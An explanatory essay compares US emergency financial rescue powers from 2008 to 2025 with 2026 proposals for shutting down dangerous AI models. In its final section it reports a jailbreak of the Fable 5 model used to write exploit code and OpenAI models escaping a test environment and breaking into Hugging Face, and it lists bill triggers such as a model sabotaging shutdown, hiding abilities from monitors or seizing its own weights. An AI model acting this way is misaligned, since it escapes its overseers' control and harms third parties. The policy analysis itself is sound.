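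The Treasury set aside up to $50 billion to back money market funds that held more than $3 trillion, or less than 2 cents for each dollar. If every fund had lost about 1.3 percent, as the Reserve Primary Fund stood to lose on Lehman, the losses would have come to roughly $40–45 billion, so the money would just have been enough even in this very bad case. The Treasury paid nothing and collected about $1.2 billion in fees over the year. In July, Paulson had hoped that having the power to rescue Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would make using it unnecessary. That approach worked for the money market funds because, unlike Fannie and Freddie, they were mostly sound.

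The episode also casts doubt on the Treasury's earlier claims about the limits of its authority. The Fed's loan for Bear Stearns, which Paulson had said in March he could not guarantee, would have fitted within the same $50 billion, and the law on the fund did not change between March and September. The two cases differ, since a halt in dollar lending to foreign banks affects exchange rates more directly than a loss on Bear's mortgages would have. But the Treasury seems to have read the law more broadly as it grew more frightened, and a broader reading in the spring might have produced a modest standing backstop without a vote in Congress.

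Congress responded within two weeks. EESA required the Treasury to use TARP money to repay the Exchange Stabilization Fund for any loss on the guarantee, and barred it from using the fund to guarantee money market funds again. Wallach (2015), in *Democratically accountable adhocracy*, finds the ban puzzlingly narrow because Congress did not outlaw other rescues of money market funds, or other uses of the Exchange Stabilization Fund that have little to do with exchange rates. He suspects that members wanted to keep the Exchange Stabilization Fund available as an all-purpose remedy.

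### Wachovia and the systemic risk exception

The FDIC must normally handle a failing bank by the method that costs its insurance fund least, even if uninsured depositors and other lenders lose money. The systemic risk exception lets officials set that rule aside. According to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010), a review by Congress's auditor, officials must find that the cheapest method would have "serious adverse effects" on the economy or financial stability, and that FDIC help would avoid or reduce them. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's Board of Governors must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury secretary then decides, after consulting the president, and must notify Congress. In 2008 the FDIC had to recover any resulting loss from the banks it insured.

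No one had used the systemic risk exception before September 2008. Wachovia was the fourth-largest American banking organization and the largest holder of a type of mortgage that let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed. Washington Mutual, the second-largest holder, failed on Thursday 25 September. FDIC's *Use of Systemic Risk Exceptions for Individual Institutions during the Financial Crisis* describes the next four days. On Thursday evening, two of Wachovia's regular lenders refused to lend to it overnight. On Friday, depositors withdrew about $5.7 billion, only 1.4 percent of its domestic deposits, but investors also declined to renew $1.1 billion of its short-term borrowing. By the end of the day, Wachovia had told its regulator that without a rescue it could not pay the claims due on Monday morning.

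On Saturday Wells Fargo was considering buying Wachovia without government help, while Citigroup wanted assistance. On Sunday morning Wells Fargo withdrew its offer and asked for help too. The two bids divided the losses on Wachovia's loans very differently.

| Bid | Loans covered, $ billion | Buyer's share of losses | FDIC's share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | 127.3 | First $2 billion, then 20% | 80% after that, up to $20 billion |
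| Citigroup | 312 | First $42 billion | Everything after that, with no limit |

The FDIC expected the Wells Fargo bid to cost it $5.6–7.2 billion, which implies losses of $9–11 billion on the loans that bid covered. It expected the Citigroup bid to cost nothing even in its most severe scenario, so it chose Citigroup, which also offered $12 billion in preferred stock and warrants. But the Citigroup bid didn't limit how much the FDIC might have to pay. If losses on Citigroup's larger pool had passed $62 billion, about 20 percent of the pool, the FDIC would have paid more than the most it could have owed under the Wells Fargo bid.

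All the approvals came through by Monday 29 September, the day the House rejected the rescue bill. GAO reports that the FDIC and the Fed projected that an ordinary closure, by either of the cheapest methods, would also cost the insurance fund nothing. The exception protected Wachovia's other lenders, who would have taken heavy losses in such a closure. Officials had just seen what happened when Washington Mutual's creditors lost money, and they feared that more money market funds would fail to repay investors a full dollar a share and that foreign depositors would leave other American banks.

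The deal lasted four days. Wells Fargo returned on 2 October with a higher offer that needed no FDIC money. An Internal Revenue Service ruling on 30 September, again issued without a vote, had helped by making it much easier for a buyer to write off an acquired bank's losses. In February 2009 Congress ended that tax break for later deals and stated in the law that the authority for it was "doubtful". The FDIC never paid anything under the exception, but its promise of support kept Wachovia open long enough for the better offer to arrive. Wells Fargo had walked away on Sunday, and Wachovia would otherwise have run out of cash on Monday.

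### A guarantee for every bank's debt

The use of the exception on 14 October is much harder to reconcile with the statute. Banks could not replace their maturing debt, and several European governments were already guaranteeing their own banks' debt. Treasury officials worried that investors would move their money to wherever the protection looked strongest. According to the FDIC's *The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program*, officials from the three agencies debated their response for about ten days, mostly over the weekend of 11–12 October.

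One part of the program guaranteed new unsecured debt, up to 125 percent of what each bank had outstanding at the end of September. The other removed the limit on deposit insurance for accounts that paid no interest, which businesses use for wages and bills. The FDIC enrolled every eligible bank and its holding company free for a month and charged those that stayed in. It wanted wide participation so that using the guarantee would not mark a bank as weak, a problem that a voluntary capital program in April would also have faced.

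Lawyers could reasonably question the FDIC's authority. The systemic risk exception reads most naturally as a way to help a particular bank in trouble, but the agencies used it to help healthy banks, as well as holding companies that the FDIC did not insure. They argued that a systemic risk finding lifts the normal restrictions and creates new authority, and that the finding can concern the whole industry. No court had ever ruled on the exception. GAO saw "some support" for the agencies' reading but also a number of questions, and asked Congress to clarify the law.

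Davison (2019) reports in *The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program* that the program guaranteed about $350 billion of debt and $800 billion of deposits at its peak, and that its fees exceeded its losses. By the end of 2009 the FDIC had collected $11 billion and paid out $6.6 billion. Almost all the claims came from the deposit guarantee, which had raised only $639 million in fees, so the large banks that issued debt were in effect paying for failures among small ones. Some analysts estimated that the guarantee cut the yield on certain debt by more than 1.4 percentage points. A bank borrowing for a year or longer paid a fee of 1 point, so by that estimate it saved at least 0.4 points.

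### What Congress took away

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the government a new power to wind down large firms, but it also cut back the older powers that officials had improvised with.

| Power | What officials did in 2008 | The rule after Congress changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Stabilization Fund | Guaranteed money market funds | No more guarantees of money market funds (EESA) |
| Section 13(3) | Lent to single firms, such as AIG | Only programs open to many firms, none of them insolvent, with the Treasury secretary's approval |
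| Systemic risk exception | Supported banks that were still open | Only for banks the FDIC has already taken over |
| FDIC guarantee of bank debt | Relied on the exception | Only for solvent banks, and only after Congress approves the maximum amount |

The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* says that Congress limited the exception to failed banks because it wanted to rule out broad programs like that of October 2008. The FDIC, the Fed and the Treasury can agree within a weekend that banks need a debt guarantee, but they must then ask Congress to approve it, the arrangement that officials had complained about in 2008. The law puts the request on a fast track, which should reduce delay, but Congress could still reject it.

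### March 2020

The pandemic tested the new limits in March 2020, when investors again ran from money market funds that held company debt. The Treasury could not guarantee the funds, so on 18 March the Fed opened a facility under Section 13(3) that lent to banks buying the funds' assets, and the Treasury backed it with $10 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund. The ban on guarantees did not cover this arrangement, which supports Wallach's point that Congress had prohibited little.

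The fund was too small to back the Fed lending that came next. On 18 March the Treasury also set out its proposals to Congress, and on 27 March President Trump signed the CARES Act, which the Senate had passed 96 to 0. The act gave the fund $500 billion, of which at least $454 billion was to absorb losses on Fed lending programs. It also suspended the ban on guaranteeing money market funds and approved FDIC debt guarantees, both until the end of the year. Neither guarantee was used.

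On 9 April 2020 the Fed announced programs that could lend up to $2.3 trillion, but those that relied on the new money from Congress lent or bought only about $40 billion. Companies could borrow from ordinary investors again within weeks after the Fed said on 23 March that it would buy their bonds, long before it bought any. In November Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend the programs, although the Fed had said it wanted them to continue. In December Congress took back $429 billion and barred the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund from backing the same facilities again without a new vote.

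The CARES Act is evidence against the officials' claim, since Congress granted an enormous financial power in nine days and almost without dissent. But by then share prices had fallen by about a third, and whole states were closing. The Act also included cheques for households and loans to small firms, much as HERA had included help for homeowners. Congress has not yet been asked to approve FDIC guarantees in a crisis that began with the banks' own mistakes.

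### Two banks in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank held the cash of technology companies, and the great majority of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit. On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and asked to withdraw about $100 billion more the next morning. Regulators closed the bank on Friday and closed Signature Bank, in New York, on Sunday. That evening the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC invoked the systemic risk exception for both banks, so every depositor had access to their money on Monday. The Fed also opened a lending program for all banks under Section 13(3), backed by $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund.

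This use stayed within the limits set in 2010. Both banks had failed, and their shareholders and many of their bondholders received no protection, whereas the Citigroup deal would have spared even Wachovia's shareholders. The FDIC initially estimated that covering the uninsured deposits would cost about $16 billion, and it recovered the cost through a charge that fell mostly on large banks.

Critics still thought the agencies had moved too soon. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2024) warns that policymakers may have "itchy trigger fingers". It notes that two mid-sized banks posed little risk to the economy in isolation and that others might have withstood the withdrawals without help. Nobody can test that, for the same reason GAO could not say what a Wachovia failure would have done. The speed of the run supports the officials' decision. Northern Rock lost a fifth of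 its deposits in three days, with queues in the street, while Silicon Valley Bank lost more than that in one day by phone and computer.

The most notable recent use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund was to help Argentina, not banks. In October 2025, shortly before Argentina's midterm elections, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the fund to buy pesos and open a $20 billion currency swap with the country's central bank. Argentina drew about $2.5 billion and had repaid it by January 2026. Democrats in Congress objected that the administration was helping a political ally, and some introduced a bill to stop it. No new restriction on the fund appears to have followed.

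### How many days each route took

The table shows the time from the day officials asked for authority, or the day a bank's trouble forced a decision, to the day the support was in place or open for use. For the programs of October 2008 and April 2020, the end date is the day they were announced.

| Case | Asked | Authorized | In use | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing powers** | | | | |
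| Money market funds | 18 Sept 2008 | 19 Sept | 29 Sept | 11 |
| Wachovia | 26 Sept 2008 | 29 Sept | 29 Sept | 3 |
| Bank debt guarantee | Early Oct 2008 | 14 Oct | 14 Oct | About 10 |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 10 March 2023 | 12 March | 13 March | 3 |
| Argentina | 24 Sept 2025 | 9 Oct | 9 Oct | 15 |
| **New votes** | | | | |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 13 July 2008 | 30 July | 7 Sept | 56 |
| Bank capital under EESA | 18 Sept 2008 | 3 Oct | 14 Oct | 26 |
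| Fed programs under the CARES Act | 18 March 2020 | 27 March | 9 April | 22 |
| **Congress first, then an existing power** | | | | |
| Mexico | 12 Jan 1995 | 31 Jan | 21 Feb | 40 |

Authorization took one to three days in the fastest cases under existing powers and nine to seventeen days when Congress had to vote. The totals exaggerate the gap in places, because the Treasury chose to wait 39 days before using the power it received in July 2008. They also understate it, because an announcement can stop a run before any money moves. The money fund guarantee had largely stopped the run on those funds before any fund could apply.

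### Whether officials should have more of these powers

Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson argue in *Firefighting* that Congress took away tools that had worked. They accept that banks have much more capital than in 2007, but they want Congress to restore the guarantees and the broader lending power before the next panic. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in his 2018 book *Last Resort* that officials broke the law more than once during the crisis because the law was too narrow for the job. He would let the lender of last resort make riskier loans and buy assets, and give firms it treats unfairly a better legal remedy.

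Nine years after the AIG rescue, the largest of a single firm in 2008, there was still no settled answer on whether it had been legal. AIG's shareholders sued over the stake the government took as a condition of the Fed's loan. In 2015 a federal judge found that Section 13(3) had not allowed the Fed to take the shares, but awarded no damages because the shares would have been worth nothing without the loan. In 2017 an appeals court threw out that ruling, finding that these shareholders had no right to bring the claim.

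The usual objection to broader powers is moral hazard. GAO concluded that the exception may weaken the incentive to manage risk if people expect officials to use it, and that officials can create this expectation without using the power. In January 2009 they announced a guarantee covering $118 billion of Bank of America's assets. They never completed it, and the bank later paid $425 million to be released from the agreement, partly because the announcement had raised confidence in the bank. None of the statutory checks applied, since the Treasury had made no formal determination.

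Withholding a rescue power does not stop lenders from expecting a rescue. Investors lent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at low interest rates for years because they believed in a government guarantee that no law contained. Lenders' expectations depend mostly on what governments did last time, so the terms of a rescue matter more than whether a statute mentions one. The 2023 rescue did less harm than the Wachovia plan because it fully protected only depositors, but companies with large deposits still learned that they can probably ignore the insurance limit.

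Others object that no member who voted for the Gold Reserve Act in 1934 was agreeing to insure American savers, and that a Treasury secretary whose decisions no other official may review can do a great deal before Congress responds. Defenders can answer that Congress did respond in 1995, 2008 and 2010, but each time it acted after the money was committed, and the limits it wrote were often narrow or temporary.

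Wallach expected "adhocracy," his term for the habit of stretching thin statutes, to be a major cause of public anger, but his verdict in the Brookings Institution's *Why America's responses to the financial crisis brought us to the edge* "largely acquits" the legal irregularities. The money fund guarantee was among the most doubtful steps, yet it never became a scandal because it succeeded and cost nothing. The fiercest outcry came in March 2009, when AIG paid bonuses that the government had no legal way to cancel. The House passed a 90 percent tax on them with 328 votes.

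The public lost trust mainly because of who benefited. By early 2010, 60 percent of Americans disapproved of the aid to banks and 32 percent approved. Improvisation added to the distrust because officials could not point to a rule that explained why AIG got a loan and Lehman did not. According to Wallach, when the Treasury tried in 2009 to buy troubled assets jointly with private investors, suspicion of a giveaway led Congress to change the terms, and most investors stayed away. He feared that if the euro had broken up in 2010, Washington could not have mounted a second rescue. The votes of March 2020 suggest that the damage was not permanent, though few voters blamed the firms that needed help that time.

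Wallach proposes a compromise between the two camps. He would have Congress set up an "accountable slush fund", a fixed sum that the Treasury could spend almost freely in the first days of a declared emergency. The secretary would have to report everything immediately, Congress could use a fast procedure to stop the spending, and a secretary who misused the money could face a fine or impeachment. Bernanke has supported a similar idea. Wallach would also have Congress write more flat prohibitions and dollar limits, because those had constrained officials in 2008. The Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids spending that Congress has not approved, stopped Paulson from backing some of the Fed's commitments.

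A fund of this kind could have covered the money market guarantee or the Fed's loan for Bear Stearns. It would have had to be several times larger to recapitalize the banks, because the effect of $250 billion wore off in three months. A Congress that balked at $40 billion of guarantees for Mexico seems unlikely to set aside a fund that large for a future Treasury secretary to use. Guarantees and procedures for closing firms are easier to put into law in advance, because they need little or no cash when Congress passes them.

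## Emergency powers over artificial intelligence in 2026

A power to switch off a dangerous AI model, like a procedure for closing a failed firm, needs almost no public money. Members of Congress proposed two such powers in July 2026, when no AI system had caused a disaster comparable to the 2008 crash. Neither had become law by early December. The Commerce Department, however, had already used an export law to take a model offline in June.

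### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Fable 5, one of the most capable AI models of its time, on 9 June 2026. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and kept it from wide release. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had taken part in testing Fable 5 and approved its release.

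Three days later, on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's account of the summer, reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

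The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and used the model to find software flaws and write code that exploited them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Lutnick's order cited a broader fear, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models.

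Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said no other department had to approve it. Most of what outsiders have heard about the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which was an interested party, though the 80 signatories had less at stake.

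The order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Others doubted that it applied, because companies usually run AI models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet, and the export regulations do not cover that remote access. No court settled the matter, because Anthropic obeyed. Lutnick's letter had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not.

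The Commerce Department first relaxed the order in late June, when it let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the controls. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. It also added a filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, but he gave no criteria for deciding when to do so.

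### A law written for something else

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law, leaves open whether the order was wise. He objects that the government had to improvise with "potentially legally questionable authorities" not designed for frontier AI, and that Anthropic got no due process. He wants Congress to write a proper framework as soon as possible.

Bullock says the government was apparently caught by surprise, which seems to conflict with the report that officials had helped test Fable 5 and cleared it a few days earlier. If the report is right, they had seen the model in advance but had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government steps in. A law that only gave them earlier access would not have fixed this.

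His complaint about process is stronger, because companies had to guess what would happen if they refused to cooperate. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for companies to show frontier models to the government before release, and expressly ruling out mandatory licensing. Kessler then told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

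When officials stretched old laws in 2008, such as the one used for the money market guarantee, they were mostly giving firms something they wanted. The Fable 5 order took something away, so the company had a reason to sue and probably had standing. If a less cooperative developer had sued and won, the government would have lost its improvised power in the middle of an emergency.

Export control also covers only part of the problem. It can keep foreigners from accessing a model, but it does not clearly let the government stop American employees from running a dangerous model inside an American company.

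### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. Lieu's office cited the OpenAI breach and the Fable 5 order in support of the bill.

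The bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The secretary of homeland security could then order a company to do any of these things after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Any of four events would count as a covered incident:

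- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- the developer or operator loses control, for example because the model pursues a goal nobody intended or gets hold of its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

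Only the second requires any harm, so the secretary could act on a warning sign, but only after the event had happened. The press release from Rep. Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a broader power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, the secretary could not order a shutdown merely because tests suggested that a model would soon do something dangerous. The bankruptcy filing that Paulson proposed as a trigger for winding down investment banks would also have come too late.

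The bill would apply to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company had at least $500 million of revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, a model released in June 2026 would fall outside the law until at least 2027, because it would have earned nothing in 2025. The drafters probably meant revenue from all of a company's large models, and the Department of Homeland Security could clarify this in its rules, which would be due within 90 days.

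A company that defied a shutdown order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could take the case to a federal appeals court.

All four events must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Developers run such tests to provoke dangerous behavior, and punishing them for finding it would discourage testing. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models were undergoing an internal evaluation when they broke out, and that one of them was not on the market. The bill covers companies that offer their models to others.

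It is therefore uncertain whether the bill would have covered the breach that prompted it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test. A homeland security secretary could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once the models left that environment. OpenAI could reply that everything the models did was part of one structured evaluation, a term the bill does not define. Adding a sentence to cover any effect on a third party that had not agreed to the test would settle the point.

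### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a much longer bill, H.R. 9925, on the same day. It would create a federal system of safety reports, audits and incident reporting for developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the emergency power.

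The two sponsors had published a 269-page draft in early June, a week before the Fable 5 order. Bullock's list of that draft's main safety provisions does not include a power to stop a model. The bill included that power by 23 July, so the events of June and July very likely prompted it.

Under Section 8, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The phrase means a present or impending danger that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The danger must come from one of three sources: help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

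The harm would have to be much larger than under the Kill Switch Act, but it would not need to have happened yet. The power would also cover development and internal use, so it could apply to a model a company had never released.

An order would normally go through two stages. The secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without notice if the danger was too close to allow it. That order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would need written findings, would last 90 days, and could be renewed only on new findings. The company could ask for a hearing, which the secretary would have to hold and decide within 30 days. If the company asked on the first day and the secretary then issued no final order, the provisional order would end by day 37.

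Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could block the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. After the hearing, the secretary who issued the order would also decide whether "adequate evidence" supported it. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, so an equally short shutdown under Section 8 could end before a judge reviewed it. But under Section 8, Anthropic would have received written reasons and the conditions for getting its model back, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

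Breaking an order could bring a penalty of $10 million per violation per day. Wilful violations would be crimes punishable by up to 10 years in prison.

Section 8 would also be the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop any other action taken on that ground. This addresses Bullock's criticism more directly than anything in the Kill Switch Act, but it might not have prevented the June order. Lutnick justified that order by citing the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could cite the same risk to keep using export controls.

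Even a sincere use of Section 8 against Fable 5 would have been difficult. The secretary would have needed to find a material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and to explain why the model's help was "not publicly available" when other models could find the same flaws.

### Europe's power to restrict models

The European Union had already passed a law of this kind, the AI Act, in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. Where it considers this "necessary and appropriate", it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15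 million, whichever is higher. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 against a model.

The EU's AI Act is the clearest counterexample to the idea that legislatures grant emergency powers only after a disaster. Nobody had died, and no company had publicly lost control of a frontier model. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, was a general law on the safety of AI products and had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, so a visible change in the technology did influence the law, but that change was a commercial success.

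The European power is weaker in an emergency than the Act's text suggests. The Commission can evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before ordering anything, and the Act does not provide for a provisional order that takes effect within hours. It governs what companies offer in the European market, so it could not stop a test in a California laboratory. The politics were also easier in Europe, because most of the leading developers were American and Europeans would bear less of the cost of a mistake.

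| | Export controls, June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, Section 8 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | European Commission |
| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | An incident that has already happened | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Breach of duties or serious risk |
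| Unreleased models | Foreign employees' access only | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | Not stated in reports of the order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Status | Withdrawn 30 June | In committee | In committee | Enforceable since 2 August |

### After the accord and the elections

Some lawmakers wanted new powers over AI, but President Trump said he did not need them. In September several leaders of AI companies warned publicly about the dangers of their technology. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that "we already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would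 cause the country to lose its lead over China.

Later that month Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord gives nobody the power to switch off a model. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), it relies mainly on measures such as internal and external auditors, though it leaves room for later regulation.

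The 3 November elections changed the prospects for both bills. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the next House and 56 to 44 in the next Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

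These majorities are enough to pass a bill in the House but not to enact one against Trump's wishes. In the Senate, Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate on most bills. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats also disagree on whether federal rules should replace state ones, and some of their incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction.

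The disagreement over state rules has little to do with emergencies, but it has already delayed the FRONTIER Act and the emergency power in it. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements on safety reports, audits and incident reporting. Trahan has been rewriting it to allow stricter state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

The Kill Switch Act is simpler, which may help it pass. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. He wants the bill passed in the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. In late November, the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

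### The case for a statutory power, and against it

Speed, the usual argument for standing authority, is a good one in a financial panic but a weaker one for AI, because the government used the Fable 5 order to take a model away from hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon without a new law. A better argument is that a statute would define what counts as dangerous, who must prove it and how a company can get its model back. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

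Acting early also gives the government time to prepare. Bullock argues that expertise in government takes far longer than days or months to build, so Congress should start before it knows exactly what it will need. Treasury officials spent ten days writing the terms of the share purchases in October 2008, which supports his argument. But a law alone does not produce competence. Trump's June order gave officials until 1 August to design a way of testing frontier models, and the deadline passed without any public sign that they had done so.

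The Fable 5 case shows the danger of abuse. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration put the company on a national security blacklist. No evidence proves that the June order was a further punishment, but when a secretary can act alone by private letter, the public has no way to tell. Under Section 8, the commerce secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could ignore the advice. The written reasons and reports to Congress would make a vindictive order easier to expose, though perhaps only after it had damaged the company.

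Mistakes are likely too. Officials would have to judge, often within hours, whether a strange result shows a dangerous ability or one that other models already have. Anthropic pointed out that no developer can promise a model that nobody will ever jailbreak, and argued that new releases would stop across the industry if every jailbreak justified a recall. A catastrophic-risk threshold guards against unwarranted recalls better than a general reference to national security.

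Johnson's worry about China is the hardest objection to weigh. If American companies might lose a model overnight, foreign customers have a reason to use a Chinese one, particularly an open-weight model they can download and run themselves. But this happened to some extent without a law. After the June order, European lawmakers complained about an American "kill switch", and *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to push back against such talk. In August five Democratic senators blamed the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" for driving customers towards Chinese models. Clear rules would reduce customers' uncertainty, but a shutdown would still be possible.

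Open-weight models also limit what any shutdown power can achieve. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order to the developer cannot remove the copies on other people's computers. The government would have to act before release, based on a prediction, when it is most likely to be wrong.

### Stopping a model and rescuing a bank

The bank rescue required Congress to approve $700 billion of public money. A shutdown power needs only a few officials, some inspectors and a law, so it is more like the procedure for winding down investment banks that Paulson and Bernanke described to Congress in July 2008 without sending a bill. Members of Congress produced two detailed texts within two days of OpenAI's disclosure in 2026. Congress had passed neither more than four months later, so the cost to taxpayers cannot be the only obstacle to such laws.

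The executive and Congress have also switched roles. In 2008 Paul Kanjorski had to press a hesitant Treasury secretary to ask for emergency powers if he needed them, whereas in 2026 members of Congress are offering powers to a president who considers his existing ones sufficient. Congress's failure to act by December is therefore poor evidence for the 2008 officials' claim about legislators, because the White House was not asking for new powers and a bill would probably need the president's signature.

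In 2008 taxpayers put up the money for the rescue, and the direct benefit went to banks that voters disliked. When the government stops an AI model, the developer and its customers bear the loss. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from one model, or about $27 million a day. An 18-day shutdown would cost it roughly $490 million in revenue, and a 45-day provisional order about $1.2 billion. Neither bill provides compensation if the danger turns out to be imaginary, whereas a central bank that lends unnecessarily usually gets its money back.

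By the same arithmetic, the Kill Switch Act's maximum fine of $20 million a day is less than the revenue from any model that earns more than $7.3 billion a year. A company with such a model could lose less by defying an order than by obeying it, although the attorney general could still ask a court to force it to comply. The European fine, which grows with turnover, and the prison sentences in the FRONTIER Act avoid this problem.

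Public opinion favors the legislators this time. Callers to congressional offices overwhelmingly opposed the rescue in September 2008. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But the opponents of a shutdown power are a few rich companies with a great deal to lose, and some of the people who would benefit from the power may never know that it prevented a disaster.

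Paulson's best reason for not asking early was that the request could itself start a run. That risk has no real equivalent for AI. Debate in Congress about how to switch off a model does not make the model more dangerous, and nothing like a run followed the two bills. The closest parallel is customers preparing to leave. After the Fable 5 order, Spencer Fane advised clients to have a tested replacement ready in case the government shut down a model they relied on. Developers may lose some business as a result, but these preparations protect customers and do not harm other companies.

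Officials who describe a jailbreak in public to justify new powers may teach others how to use it. They could instead brief members of Congress privately, as both bills allow for some information about actual orders or incidents. Trump also has a financial reason to discourage alarming talk, since AP reports that he sees AI as an engine of the stock market. But a fall in technology shares would not cut off the companies' cash overnight the way a run does.

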